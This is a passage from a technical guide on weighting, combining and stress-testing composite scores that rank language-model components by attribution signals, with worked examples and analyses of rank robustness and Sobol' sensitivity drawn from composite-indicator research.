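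In the dean's second case, the formula gives weights of 0.46 for publications and 0.27 for each of the other two, and all three squared correlations become 0.46. For the five components, equal influence requires weights of 0.23 on the gradient, 0.40 on activation and 0.36 on ablation. All three squared correlations are then 0.36, and the order changes from B, A, C, D, E to B, C, A, D, E. C rises because it has by far the highest activation. The new order is an improvement only if the researcher wants activation to count as much as the other two signals.

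The formula can also produce negative weights when the targets are equal. Suppose signal 1 correlates at 0.9 with signals 2 and 3, which correlate at 0.7 with each other. The formula gives weights of −1, 1 and 1. All three signals then have a squared correlation of 0.8 with the composite, as intended, but raising only a component's value on signal 1 lowers its score. A plain average gives squared correlations of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.85, and few researchers would reverse the meaning of a signal to remove such a small imbalance.

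Nearly identical signals also make the weights unstable. The table below gives an example where signal 1 should count twice as much as signal 2.

| Correlation between the signals | Weight on signal 1 | Weight on signal 2 | Squared correlations with the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.95 and 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 2.13 | −1.13 | 0.84 and 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 3.85 | −2.85 | 0.62 and 0.31 |
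| 0.99 | 17.57 | −16.57 | 0.20 and 0.10 |

The ratio of influence is 2 to 1 in every row, but at a correlation of 0.99 the composite has little in common with either signal. It mostly magnifies the small differences between them, which may be noise. If the correlation rose from 0.95 on one set of prompts to 0.99 on another, the weights would more than quadruple.

Beauducel and Kock's script adds a tiny constant to the diagonal of R when R is almost impossible to invert. For two signals, this happens only when their correlation is above about 0.999995, so it would not help in any row of the table. A researcher with two nearly identical signals can avoid the problem by dropping one or averaging the two before setting weights.

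Publishing the main effects next to the nominal weights is simpler, and Paruolo and colleagues recommend it. Readers can then see how much each signal actually affects the score, and the formula stays easy to understand.

### Equal, expert and data-driven weights

The table below compares four ways of setting the weights, using the z-scores of the five components. The expert weights are invented to represent a researcher who cares most about ablation. Cells with three numbers list gradient, activation, and ablation in that order.

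| Method | Weights | Squared correlations | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.24, 0.36 | B, A, C, D, E |
| Expert weights | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.04, 0.69 | B, A, D, C, E |
| Equal influence (Beauducel and Kock) | 0.23, 0.40, 0.36 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | B, C, A, D, E |
| First principal component | 0.59, −0.30, 0.71 | 0.48, 0.12, 0.69 | A, B, D, E, C |

Equal weights are easy to explain and leave no room for tuning. They are still a choice, and adding a near-duplicate of one signal would raise that signal's influence even though the weights stay equal.

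Expert weights make the researcher's priorities explicit, but a signal's influence on the score can differ from what the expert intended. In the table, activation has a weight of 0.20 but a squared correlation of only 0.04. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* describes a modest correction used in the Global Innovation Index, whose developers restrict the weights to 0.5 or 1 and choose between them so that the indicators have similar influence.

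Principal component analysis gives activation a negative weight, much as it did to the environmental indicators in da Silva Vieira and colleagues' comparison, so C ranks last, behind E, even though C scores higher on all three signals. The method maximises the composite's variance, which has nothing to do with a component's importance, so it is a poor choice unless the signals all measure the same thing and correlate positively. Paruolo and colleagues note that the developers of an index of product market regulation replaced principal component analysis with a simpler and more transparent method.

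*The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* combines expert and data-driven weights. Experts set a minimum and maximum for each weight, and an algorithm then picks the weights within those limits that best separate the items. The resulting index separates items better than equal or purely expert weights do. This is expected, since the algorithm chose the weights for that purpose, and it doesn't show that the scores are correct.

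In a study of circuits, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined three gradient-based estimates of how much each connection in a language model matters. The plain mean worked better than a weighted average, the maximum or the minimum. They did not rescale the estimates, because all three approximate the same patching effect.

Even so, the mean was no better overall than the best single method. On the private test data, both averaged 1.59 on the benchmark's measure of circuit performance, where higher is better. The mean did better on two of the three combinations of model and task, but on multiple-choice questions it scored 0.79, compared with 1.15 for the single method. The average rose to 1.83 when Mondorf and colleagues added edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. Edge pruning alone, starting from one of the gradient-based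 estimates, scored 1.75. In this case, adding a different kind of signal helped more than adjusting the weights.

### Optimised weights

Researchers have also used algorithms to find the weights that score best on some measure of quality. Early work did this for attributions to input features. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, studied convex combinations of attribution methods and looked for the weights that minimise sensitivity, meaning how much an explanation changes between similar inputs.

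The sensitivity of a weighted average of explanations is at most the weighted mean of their separate sensitivities. This limit is lowest when all the weight is on the less sensitive method, which means not combining the methods at all. A mix can still be less sensitive than either method alone, because changes can cancel. If one method's attribution rises by 0.2 and the other's falls by 0.2, their equally weighted average stays the same.

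Bhatt and colleagues also showed that averaging can make an explanation harder to read. If one method attributes everything to feature 1 and another to feature 2, the average splits the attribution between them.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, showed how to find the true optimum. Many common quality measures are averages of squared errors. For these, the best weights are the solution of a quadratic problem with a single minimum value, which standard software finds quickly. The combination's error equals

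weighted average of the methods' errors − a term that grows with the differences between the methods.

Combining attribution methods helps most when the methods are individually good but disagree. Decker and colleagues tested this on 500 images with several image classifiers, using separate weights for each image. One of their measures was infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts when parts of the image are blurred and the actual change. For ResNet18, infidelity was 2.92 with the best single method, 2.93 with the plain average and 2.60 with optimised weights.

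Improving one measure sometimes made another worse. Weights that Decker and colleagues optimised for low sensitivity gave an infidelity of 2.96, slightly worse than that of the plain average. For many methods, the weights also ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 across images, and the typical weights differed between classifiers.

Weights that change with each input are a serious obstacle to ranking model components. A head's score usually summarises many inputs, and how much each signal counts relative to the others would differ from one input to the next. A researcher would need one set of weights for the whole list, which would lose some of the gain that Decker and colleagues report.

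*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) sets weights by several measures at once. For each prediction, the method goes through these steps:

1. Three explainers (LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which finds rules that fix a prediction) each rank the input features.
2. Three metrics score every ranking for complexity, stability and faithfulness.
3. A decision method called TOPSIS turns the metrics into one weight per explainer. The weight is d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻), where d⁺ is the distance to an imaginary explainer with the best value on every metric and d⁻ is the distance to one with the worst.
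4. A feature gets 1 point for first place, 1/4 for second, 1/9 for third and so on, and the combined score is the weighted sum of its points.

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted a combined ranking that was not the worst on any metric. On a German credit dataset, its average place among the four explanations (1 is best) was 1.6 for complexity, 2.4 for stability and 2.1 for faithfulness. SHAP alone did better on stability (1.0) and slightly better on faithfulness (2.0), but much worse on complexity (3.4).

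The combined ranking did not always meet its goal. On another credit dataset, with a different decision method in step 3, its average place for faithfulness was the worst, at 3.1. When a version of Condorcet's rule replaced the weighted sum in step 4, the combined ranking came last or nearly last for complexity on all five datasets. These averages cover only five or ten predictions each, so small differences between them mean little.

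### Tuning and testing on the same metric

The best weighted combination can't do worse than the best single signal on the metric and data used to tune it, because the options include putting all the weight on that signal. An improvement there is almost guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the score is right.

The studies differ in how far they separate tuning from testing:

| Study | Tuning | Testing |
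|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Three metrics on each prediction | The same metrics on the same predictions |
| Mondorf and colleagues (settings for edge pruning) | Two benchmark metrics on validation data | The same metrics on private test data |
| Decker and colleagues | 50 random changes to each image | 200 new changes to the same image, plus other metrics |

The grid-searched protein-network score had a similar weakness, because the same four genes guided its design and appeared in its results.

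New data protect against weights that fit the noise in one sample, but not against a flaw in the metric itself. In the earlier example of two components that can each replace the other, tuning the weights to predict single-component ablation would produce a score that ranks both components low. The score would also do well on new prompts, because single-component ablation underestimates both components there too.

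A metric that played no part in the tuning is a better test. Decker and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. With 10% of the pixels removed, their measure of the fall was 3.36 for the weights optimised for low sensitivity, compared with 2.21 for the plain average and 3.09 for the best single method. This is the strongest evidence that their gains are more than an effect of tuning, although it comes from one classifier and still relies on altered images.

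Researchers who study components can also tune the weights against direct measurements. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes one such method, Guided-AP, which performs exact activation patching on a few components, learns the systematic errors of attribution patching from them, and corrects the estimates for the rest. To apply the same idea to a composite, a researcher could patch 60 randomly chosen heads, fit the weights on 40, and use the other 20 to compare the composite with the plain average and with the best single signal.

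Negative weights are acceptable in that setting. If one signal equals the true effect plus an error, and another contains only that error, subtracting the second from the first gives the true effect. The weights are part of a prediction that the researcher can check, and they don't have to represent how much each signal matters.

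## Recomputing the ranking under other reasonable constructions

After a researcher chooses a construction, uncertainty analysis tests how much the ranking depends on that choice. If a component's rank changes when the construction changes, its result is the range of ranks it receives, not just the rank from the original formula.

### The procedure

1. List the choices behind the score, including the choice of signals.
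2. Write down the alternatives for each choice and a reason for each alternative.
3. Combine the alternatives. If there are only a few combinations, use them all. Otherwise, decide how often each alternative should come up and draw combinations at random.
4. Recompute the whole ranking for each combination.
5. Report each component's ranks as a range, next to its rank in the original construction.

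*Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter of the guide to the COINr software package for composite indicators, recommends varying the assumptions that have plausible alternatives and are practical to change. Most alternatives take very little computation to test, because the researcher can store the signals and redo only the arithmetic. But changing a choice that alters a signal itself, such as the replacement value in ablation, requires running the model again.

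The OECD Handbook applies the procedure to the Technology Achievement Index. Each run draws a scaling method, an indicator to leave out (or none), one of three combining rules, one of three weighting methods, and one of 20 experts to supply the weights. All of these vary at the same time, because the effect of one choice can depend on another. Some combinations are impossible. For example, z-scores are negative for below-average values, so they don't work with a geometric mean. Each run produces a rank for every country and a summary of the whole list:

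average shift = sum of |new rank − published rank| / number of countries.

Across 23 countries, ranks shifted by almost three places on average. With equal weights, South Korea ranked 5th under the arithmetic mean and 16th under the geometric mean. Ranks were much more stable in a second analysis, which covered 72 countries and used only the arithmetic mean. The Handbook concludes that an index is very unlikely to be robust if its builders disagree about the combining rule, and recommends that they agree on one. A researcher can also settle on one rule if what the score is meant to measure determines how far a high value on one component should offset a low value on another.

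In the five-component example, a researcher could reasonably leave out any one of the three signals. The gradient can be 0 for a component that matters, activation contains no information about the output, and ablation shouldn't be in the score if the researcher plans to test the top components by ablating them. The table below pairs each of these alternatives with two combining rules, using min-max scaling and equal weights.

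| Signals | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All three | B, A, C, D, E | B, A, C, D, E |
| Without gradient | B, D, C, A, E | B, D, C, A, E |
| Without activation | A, B, D, C, E | A, B, D, C, E |
| Without ablation | C, A, B, D, E | C, B, A, D, E |

Across the eight constructions, A and C range from 1st to 4th, B from 1st to 3rd, and D from 2nd to 4th. E is always last.

### Rank acceptability

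Weights can take infinitely many values, so researchers usually sample them. In *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA), they draw many sets of weights and rank the items with each set. An item's rank acceptability is the share of draws in which it takes a given rank.

For three signals, a simple way to make all sets of weights equally likely is to draw two random numbers between 0 and 1 and use the lengths of the three gaps they create as the weights. Drawing three random numbers and dividing them by their sum makes nearly equal weights more common. With 1,000 draws, an estimated share of 37% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

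With only three signals, it is also possible to calculate the shares exactly. These are the results for the arithmetic mean of the min-max values when all sets of weights are equally likely (rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding):

| Component | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | 9% | 36% | 18% | 0% |
| B | 26% | 69% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 26% | 10% | 25% | 39% | 0% |
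| D | 11% | 12% | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

B leads at equal weights, but it is first in only about a quarter of all weightings. A is first most often, but it comes third or fourth in more than half of the weightings. B is in the top two in 94% of them, so a team with time to study two components should include B.

SMAA also counts how often one item beats another. B beats A in 61% of weightings, beats C in 70% and beats D in 88%. A can come first more often than any other item and still lose to B in most weightings, because B, C and D split the remaining first places.

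Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, applied SMAA to the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries on seven criteria. They drew random weights and ranked the countries by pairwise wins. The United States and China stayed first and second, but the United Kingdom dropped from fourth to seventh. With the published weights, moving one percentage point from operating environment to infrastructure was enough to make Canada and South Korea swap places.

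### Who decides which weights are reasonable

The set of weights a researcher tests can determine the result. The table below shows how often each of the five components ranks first under four such sets.

| Weights tested | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each up to 25% above or below one third, then rescaled | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Each between 1/6 and 1/2 | 32% | 62% | 6% | 0% |
| Any weights | 37% | 26% | 26% | 11% |
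| Any weights with ablation highest and activation lowest | 36% | 32% | 0% | 32% |

Researchers could choose the set that supports their view of B, because B leads in 89% of cases in the first set but only 26% in the third.

An even narrower test can make B's lead look completely safe. If the other two weights stay equal, A overtakes B only once the gradient weight passes 0.385, so raising it by five percentage points, from 0.333 to 0.383, leaves B in first place. But if all five points come from the activation weight, A moves ahead. Allowing any weights can make B's lead look too fragile, because the test then includes weights near zero, which effectively drop a signal the researcher has already decided to include.

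Auditors face the same trade-off. Saisana and d'Hombres, in *JRC Statistical Audit of Commitment to Reducing Inequality Index*, varied the index's three equal weights by up to 25% in either direction. They wanted a range wide enough for a meaningful test but narrow enough to respect the developers' view that the three parts should count equally. That argument is reasonable, but it would also have supported 20% or 30%.

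Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, assume that the people involved have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for the indicators. They call a comparison between two items robust if the same item stays ahead, or at least level, under every weighting within those limits.

The gap between two items' scores changes linearly with the weights, so the leader's smallest gap always occurs at a corner of the allowed region. The test can therefore check the corners instead of using random draws. *Weighting and comparison robustness with composite indicators* (Seth, Foster and McGillivray, 2021) gives an example with three indicators and each weight limited to between 1/6 and 1/2. The corners are the six ways of assigning the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the indicators, so six calculations are enough.

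With these limits, B scores at least 0.08 higher than D at all six corners of the five-component example. Every other pair among A, B, C and D changes order at at least one corner. The method applies to weighted sums, but a researcher using a geometric mean can take logarithms first, as Seth and colleagues do.

One robustness test of changes in the Human Development Index used limits of 0.10 and 0.75. From 2005 to 2010, the arithmetic version of the index rose in 121 of 123 countries, and the rise was robust in 110 of them. From 1980 to 1985, it rose in 111 countries, but the rise was robust in only 81.

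They also cite three earlier studies of the index, whose results depended heavily on the scope of the test. In one, 70% of the pairwise comparisons between countries in 1998 and 2004 were fully robust to changes in the weights. Another also varied the scaling and the combining rule, and found that 75% of comparisons in 2002 were not robust. In the third, only 7 of the 45 comparisons among the top ten countries in 2014 held under every weighting. The top of a ranking can therefore be much less stable than the rest.

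A research team can take the limits from weights in earlier studies or ask colleagues who favour different signals to propose them, because attribution research has no group of governments or agencies that could negotiate them. The team should fix the limits before it sees how they affect the ranking, and publish its reasons for choosing them.

### Dominance

Some comparisons don't depend on the limits. One item dominates another if it is at least as high on every signal and higher on at least one. No choice of positive weights can then put the dominated item ahead, and neither can any scaling that keeps the order of the values or any combining rule that never lowers a score when a signal rises.

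A, B, C and D all dominate E, so E ranks last under every weighting that has no negative weights. In the earlier example, principal component analysis ranked C behind E because it gave activation a negative weight.

A recent AI benchmark shows how much of a ranking dominance can settle. In Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, AI models run a simulated online clothing shop. The score gives a weight of 0.7 to business results, 0.2 to reliability and 0.1 to continuity, which is the share of working periods that the model attended. All the models and the human experts scored 1 on continuity, so only the other two parts can separate them:

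| | Business | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |

Dominance determines the order of 26 of the 28 pairs. The order of the other two depends on the ratio of the business weight to the reliability weight. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol only if this ratio is above about 1.9, and the human experts lead DeepSeek-V4-Pro only if it is below about 6.1. The actual ratio is 3.5, so a small change in the weights would not reverse either result.

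Dominance is less common when the signals are unrelated. With k independent signals and no ties, the chance that one of two random items dominates the other is 1/2^(k − 1), which is 50% for two signals, 25% for three and 12.5% for four. Among the five components, dominance determines the order of only the four pairs that involve E.

Measurement errors can also change which models dominate others. Qwen3.8-Max dominates GPT-5.6 Sol partly because its reliability is 0.805 and GPT-5.6 Sol's is 0.799, a difference small enough that a few more runs could reverse it.

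### Partial orders

A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unordered. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) use one to rank input features when many models predict about equally well but give different explanations. They rank one feature above another only if all the good models agree on that order.

An example of the method uses five neural networks trained on synthetic data. Two features, x₁ and x₂, have exactly the same role in the formula that generated the data. Four of the networks rank x₂ above x₁ for a chosen input, so averaging the attributions or the ranks also puts x₂ first. The fifth network does not, but it has the second-lowest prediction error of the five, so there is no good reason to ignore it. The partial order leaves x₁ and x₂ unordered and ranks both above the other two features.

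Laberge and colleagues also prove that every comparison in their partial order holds in the averaged rankings. The partial order omits only the comparisons whose direction differs among good models.

A researcher can likewise keep a comparison only if it holds in every construction. When each weight lies between 1/6 and 1/2, this rule adds "B is above D" to the four comparisons with E and leaves the order within the other five pairs undecided.

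Requiring full agreement is strict, because one odd construction among thousands can remove a comparison. A researcher could require 95% agreement instead, but should then check each comparison separately. If B beats D in 95% of constructions and D beats a third component in 95%, B could beat that third component in as few as 90%.

### Adding sampling error

The analysis so far treats every signal as exact. Saisana and d'Hombres also assume that the data in the index contain no errors. They call their ranges "confidence intervals", but a 90% interval of this kind contains the middle 90% of the simulated ranks. It does not show how the ranks would change with new data.

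Attribution signals usually average over a sample of prompts, and another sample would give other values. To include this error, a researcher can store each signal for every component and prompt, then repeat these steps:

1. Draw as many prompts as there are in the original set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recompute every signal from those prompts, along with any scaling limits that come from the data.
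3. Draw a construction and rank the components.

Each repetition should use the same prompts for all signals and components, because an unusual prompt can affect many of them at once. The analysis can be run varying only the prompts, then only the construction, and then both, to show how much uncertainty comes from each source and from the two combined.

Sampling error and sensitivity to the weights require different remedies. At equal weights, B leads A by 0.042. If this gap has a standard error of 0.05 across samples of prompts and the errors are roughly normal, A would lead in about 20% of resamples. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error and reduce that share to about 5%. But B also fails to lead in 74% of all weightings, and more prompts would not change that. Only a good argument for narrower limits on the weights could reduce that percentage.

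### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI tests more constructions than most indices do. The index ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI. As Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, explain, it gives a weight of 0.6 to AI policy, 0.1 to civil society engagement and 0.3 to enabling conditions, such as the rule of law. An independent audit before publication compared 47 constructions:

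| Type of construction | Number |
|---|---|
| Seven scaling methods, each with three sets of weights and two kinds of average | 42 |
| Rankings built directly from indicator ranks, including two versions of Borda's rule | 4 |
| Pairwise comparison of the three main parts (Copeland's rule) | 1 |

The three sets of weights were the index's own, equal weights and random weights. The largest changes came from Copeland's rule and from geometric averages, especially with equal weights. Geometric averages changed the ranking so much mainly because many countries score zero on many indicators, and the auditors had already reduced the effect of zeros by adding 50 to the scores before averaging and subtracting it afterwards. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is also zero on most inputs, so an attribution score that uses these features could be just as sensitive to geometric averaging.

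The published intervals leave out the constructions that changed the ranking most. They use only the 15 that combine a linear scaling method with arithmetic averages, and they drop each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues consider these intervals easier to interpret and closer to the index's own method. They also argue that AI governance is so new that a country should be able to offset zeros with higher scores elsewhere. That is a legitimate reason to prefer arithmetic averages, but readers who see only the intervals cannot tell how much the ranking depends on that choice.

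Even among the linear constructions, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places. Norway ranked first in every linear construction. China's published rank of 42nd is near the best end of its interval of 40 to 72, while South Africa's published rank of 77th is near the worst end of its interval of 48 to 79. The published ranks alone don't show where a country falls within its interval.

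### How a high correlation can hide reordering

Researchers often summarise robustness with a single correlation between the original ranking and the alternatives. The results in *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) show the limits of this summary. ABAQUS scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by the resources available for language technology. It combines six measures, weighted 6 for AI models, 5 each for text collections and benchmarks, 4 for parallel translations, and 2 each for grammars and dictionaries.

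Massoud and Ahmadi recomputed the scores 1,000 times, each time multiplying every weight by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the original ranking, for all languages with a score above zero and within each range of scores:

| Original score | Languages | Random weights (mean) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All above 0 | 4,559 | 0.989 | 0.959 |
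| 0–10 | 2,403 | 0.941 | 0.832 |
| 10–20 | 518 | 0.866 | 0.220 |
| 20–50 | 1,444 | 0.972 | 0.931 |
| 50–100 | 194 | 0.992 | 0.950 |

Equal weights preserve almost none of the original order among languages with scores between 10 and 20, even though the overall correlations suggest that the weights hardly matter. This is probably because these languages reach similar scores in different ways. For example, a language with the maximum for grammars and dictionaries and nothing else would start at 16.7 points, and one with only a score of 0.6 for AI models would start at 15. Equal weights would move them to 33.3 and 10.

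The random draws were also unlikely to reveal this problem. To make all six weights equal, a draw would have to halve the weight on AI models and raise those on grammars and dictionaries by exactly 50%. Equal weights are therefore at the edge of the range tested, although they are the simplest alternative. Massoud and Ahmadi found the problem because they tested equal weights separately and reported each range of scores. They advise readers to treat individual ranks for scores below 50 as indicative only.

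The same thing can happen at the top of an attribution ranking. Suppose two constructions rank 100 attention heads identically, except that the top ten heads in one are in places 11 to 20 in the other, and the reverse. Each of these 20 heads moves ten places, so the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 · (20 · 10²) / (100 · (100² − 1)) = 0.988.

This correlation is almost the same as the mean correlation in ABAQUS, yet two teams that each studied the top ten heads would have no heads in common. A researcher should therefore measure stability in the part of the ranking that people will use. For a shortlist, the Jaccard overlap is more informative than the correlation. It is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one, which here is 0.

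### How to report the results

The basic format is a table with each item's original rank, median rank and range. Saisana and d'Hombres publish such a table for 152 countries, based on 4,000 simulations that vary the weights, the combining rule and the treatment of missing data. Georgia ranks 89th in the index, but its median rank is 125 and its 90% interval runs from 74 to 144. Georgia therefore ranks much higher under the original formula than in a typical simulation, which readers could not tell from the interval alone.

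For the five components, with each weight between 1/6 and 1/2, the table would look like this:

| Component | Rank at equal weights | Median rank | Full range | In the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 1–3 | over 99% |
| A | 2 | 2 | 1–4 | 67% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1–4 | 26% |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2–4 | 7% |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The last column matters most to a team that will study two components. With a long list, the team can use this column to sort components into three tiers, such as those that make the shortlist in at least 95% of constructions, those that make it in at most 5%, and those in between. Here B is in, E is out, and the weights determine whether A, C and D make the shortlist. The team could choose A as its second component, as long as it reports that this choice is less certain.

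Rank ranges have one important weakness, which is that two ranges can overlap even if one component always beats the other. B's range of 1–3 overlaps with D's range of 2–4, but B is ahead of D under every weighting allowed here. A partial-order diagram, also known as a Hasse diagram, makes this visible. A component is always ahead of those it can reach by following lines downwards:

```
A     B     C
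 \    |    /
  \   D   /
   \  |  /
    \ | /
      E
```

No downward path connects A, B and C, so their order depends on the weights. A diagram of several hundred components would be unreadable, but a researcher can draw one for the 10 or 20 shortlist candidates and give the ranges for the rest in a table.

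## Finding which choice moves the ranking

When ranks vary widely across constructions, a researcher can use sensitivity analysis to find which choice causes the variation. The analysis gives two numbers for each choice, called Sobol' indices.

### First-order and total-effect indices

Let Y be a number that summarises one construction's result, such as how far component B leads component A. Let Xᵢ be one of the choices, such as the scaling method. Its first-order index is

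Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The researcher calculates it by averaging Y over all the constructions that use each option, then dividing the variance of those averages by the variance of Y. This is the main effect of a choice rather than a signal, so it gives the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the researcher fixed that choice.

The total-effect index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | every choice except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

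*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice's total-order index, T, as the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other choice were fixed. T includes the choice's own effect, which is its first-order index S, and all its interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. With three choices, T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. If there are no interactions, S and T are equal for each choice and the first-order indices add up to 1.

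Ten choices produce 45 pairwise interactions and 1,023 terms in total, so researchers usually report only S and T for each choice. A gap between S and T shows that a choice interacts with others, but doesn't show which ones.

The OECD Handbook connects each index to a decision. The input with the highest S is the best one to settle first, and a researcher can safely fix an input at any value only if its T is zero. For an attribution score, this leads to the following advice:

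| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| High S | Settle this choice first, or publish a ranking for each option |
| Low S, high T | Settle it together with the choices it interacts with |
| T near 0 | Use any reasonable option and stop varying it |

A researcher has to justify the choice of scaling method by what the score is meant to measure, because there is no true method that more data could reveal.

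### A calculation with two choices

In the five-component example, suppose the researcher is unsure whether to include activation and whether the gradient should count twice as much as each other signal. With min-max scaling and the arithmetic mean, B's score minus A's is:

| | Equal weights | Gradient counts double | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation | 0.042 | −0.093 | −0.026 |
| Without activation | −0.159 | −0.273 | −0.216 |
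| Average | −0.059 | −0.183 | −0.121 |

The variance of the four results is 0.01296. The averages with and without activation each lie 0.095 from the overall average, so their variance is 0.00905. The first-order index for including activation is therefore 0.00905/0.01296, or 70%. The averages for the two sets of weights have a variance of 0.00388, so the index for the choice of weights is 30%. The interaction between the two choices accounts for the remaining 0.2%.

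The researcher should therefore first decide whether to include activation size. If the score is meant to estimate the effect of removing a component, activation size should be left out because it doesn't estimate that effect. A then ranks above B with either set of weights, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between the weights to rank the two.

The three TabPFN heads show a much stronger interaction. These are head 0's leads over head 1 in the four constructions from the first section:

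| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of highest value | 0.207 | 0.133 |
| Min-max | 0.653 | 0 |

The combining rule has a first-order index of 0.55 and a total effect of 0.90. Scaling has a first-order index of 0.10, but its total effect is 0.45. A researcher who looked only at first-order indices might treat scaling as minor, although switching to min-max scaling more than triples the lead under one kind of average and removes it under the other.

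### Why changing one choice at a time misses interactions

Many researchers start from their preferred construction, change one choice, record the result, and change it back before trying the next. Suppose they start with the arithmetic mean and shares of the highest value for the TabPFN heads. Switching to the geometric mean lowers head 0's lead by 0.07, and switching from shares to min-max scaling raises it by 0.45. Adding these changes to the original lead predicts a lead of 0.58 when both switches are made together, but the actual lead is 0.

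The result also depends on the starting point. In the calculation for A and B, A is ahead when the score excludes activation and gives the gradient double weight. If a researcher starts there and makes only one change, either adding activation or equalising the weights, A stays ahead. Neither choice then seems to affect the order, but making both changes puts B ahead.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem with changing one input at a time, using a geometric argument from an earlier paper, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If the possible values of three uncertain inputs form a cube with the original construction at the centre, changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. This ball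 fills about half of a three-dimensional cube but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one.

For choices with discrete options, a researcher can count the possible constructions. Five choices with three options each make 243 constructions, and changing one choice at a time from a baseline tests only 11 of them.

Saltelli and colleagues also explain why changing one input at a time remains popular. The cause of any difference is obvious, and researchers are often reluctant to move far from a baseline they trust. Varying all the inputs together may also produce an inconveniently wide range of results.

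### The Technology Achievement Index

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola applied both indices to the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, including patents, internet use and schooling, to rank 72 countries. In their 2005 paper in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, they varied ten inputs together, including the scaling method and the weighting scheme, and recomputed the ranking 11,264 times.

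The Netherlands fell from sixth place in the published index to ninth, while Singapore rose from tenth to sixth. The average shift in rank summarises such movements across the whole list. In a sensitivity analysis of this shift, the weighting scheme had a first-order index of 0.21 and a total effect of 0.56. On average, fixing the scheme alone would therefore remove about a fifth of the variance in the shift, whereas more than half would remain if every other choice were fixed instead. The scaling method had little effect.

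The study did not vary the combining rule or leave out any indicators. The OECD Handbook's two analyses from the previous section both leave out indicators, and the one with 23 countries also varies the combining rule. Its weighting schemes include budget allocation and pairwise comparisons of indicators by experts. Each table cell gives the first-order index and then the total effect on the average shift in rank.

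| Choice | 23 countries, three combining rules | 72 countries, weighted sums only |
|---|---|---|
| Combining rule | 0.25, 0.43 | Fixed |
| Indicator left out | 0.15, 0.44 | 0.14, 0.21 |
| Expert who supplies the weights | 0.07, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.59 |
| Weighting scheme | 0.04, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.62 |
| Scaling | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.02 |
| Treatment of missing data | Not varied | 0.00, 0.01 |

In the analysis of 23 countries, the first-order indices add up to 0.50, so interactions cause half of the variance. The weighting scheme's total effect is eight times its first-order index, partly because the same expert can give different weights under different schemes. The first-order index alone, at 0.04, would make the scheme look negligible.

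The Handbook describes one interaction that affected the Netherlands' rank. The country ranked well when the geometric mean was combined with weights from a budget of points, and badly when a Condorcet-type rule was combined with weights from pairwise comparisons. Interactions accounted for 35% of the variance in the Netherlands' rank and 73% of the variance in the United Kingdom's.

Scaling can have much higher indices in other composites. An older guide to COINr analyses an index of 51 countries in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. It varies the scaling method (min-max, ranks or distance to the highest value), the weights and the treatment of missing data. Scaling had by far the largest indices, at 0.54 and 0.80, probably because converting values to ranks changes their distribution so much.

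The current guide to COINr uses the same index and data, but the only scaling methods it compares are min-max and z-scores. It also varies the weights, the treatment of extreme values and the choice between arithmetic and geometric means. In that analysis, the choice of mean matters most. The two guides' results differ because they test different alternatives.

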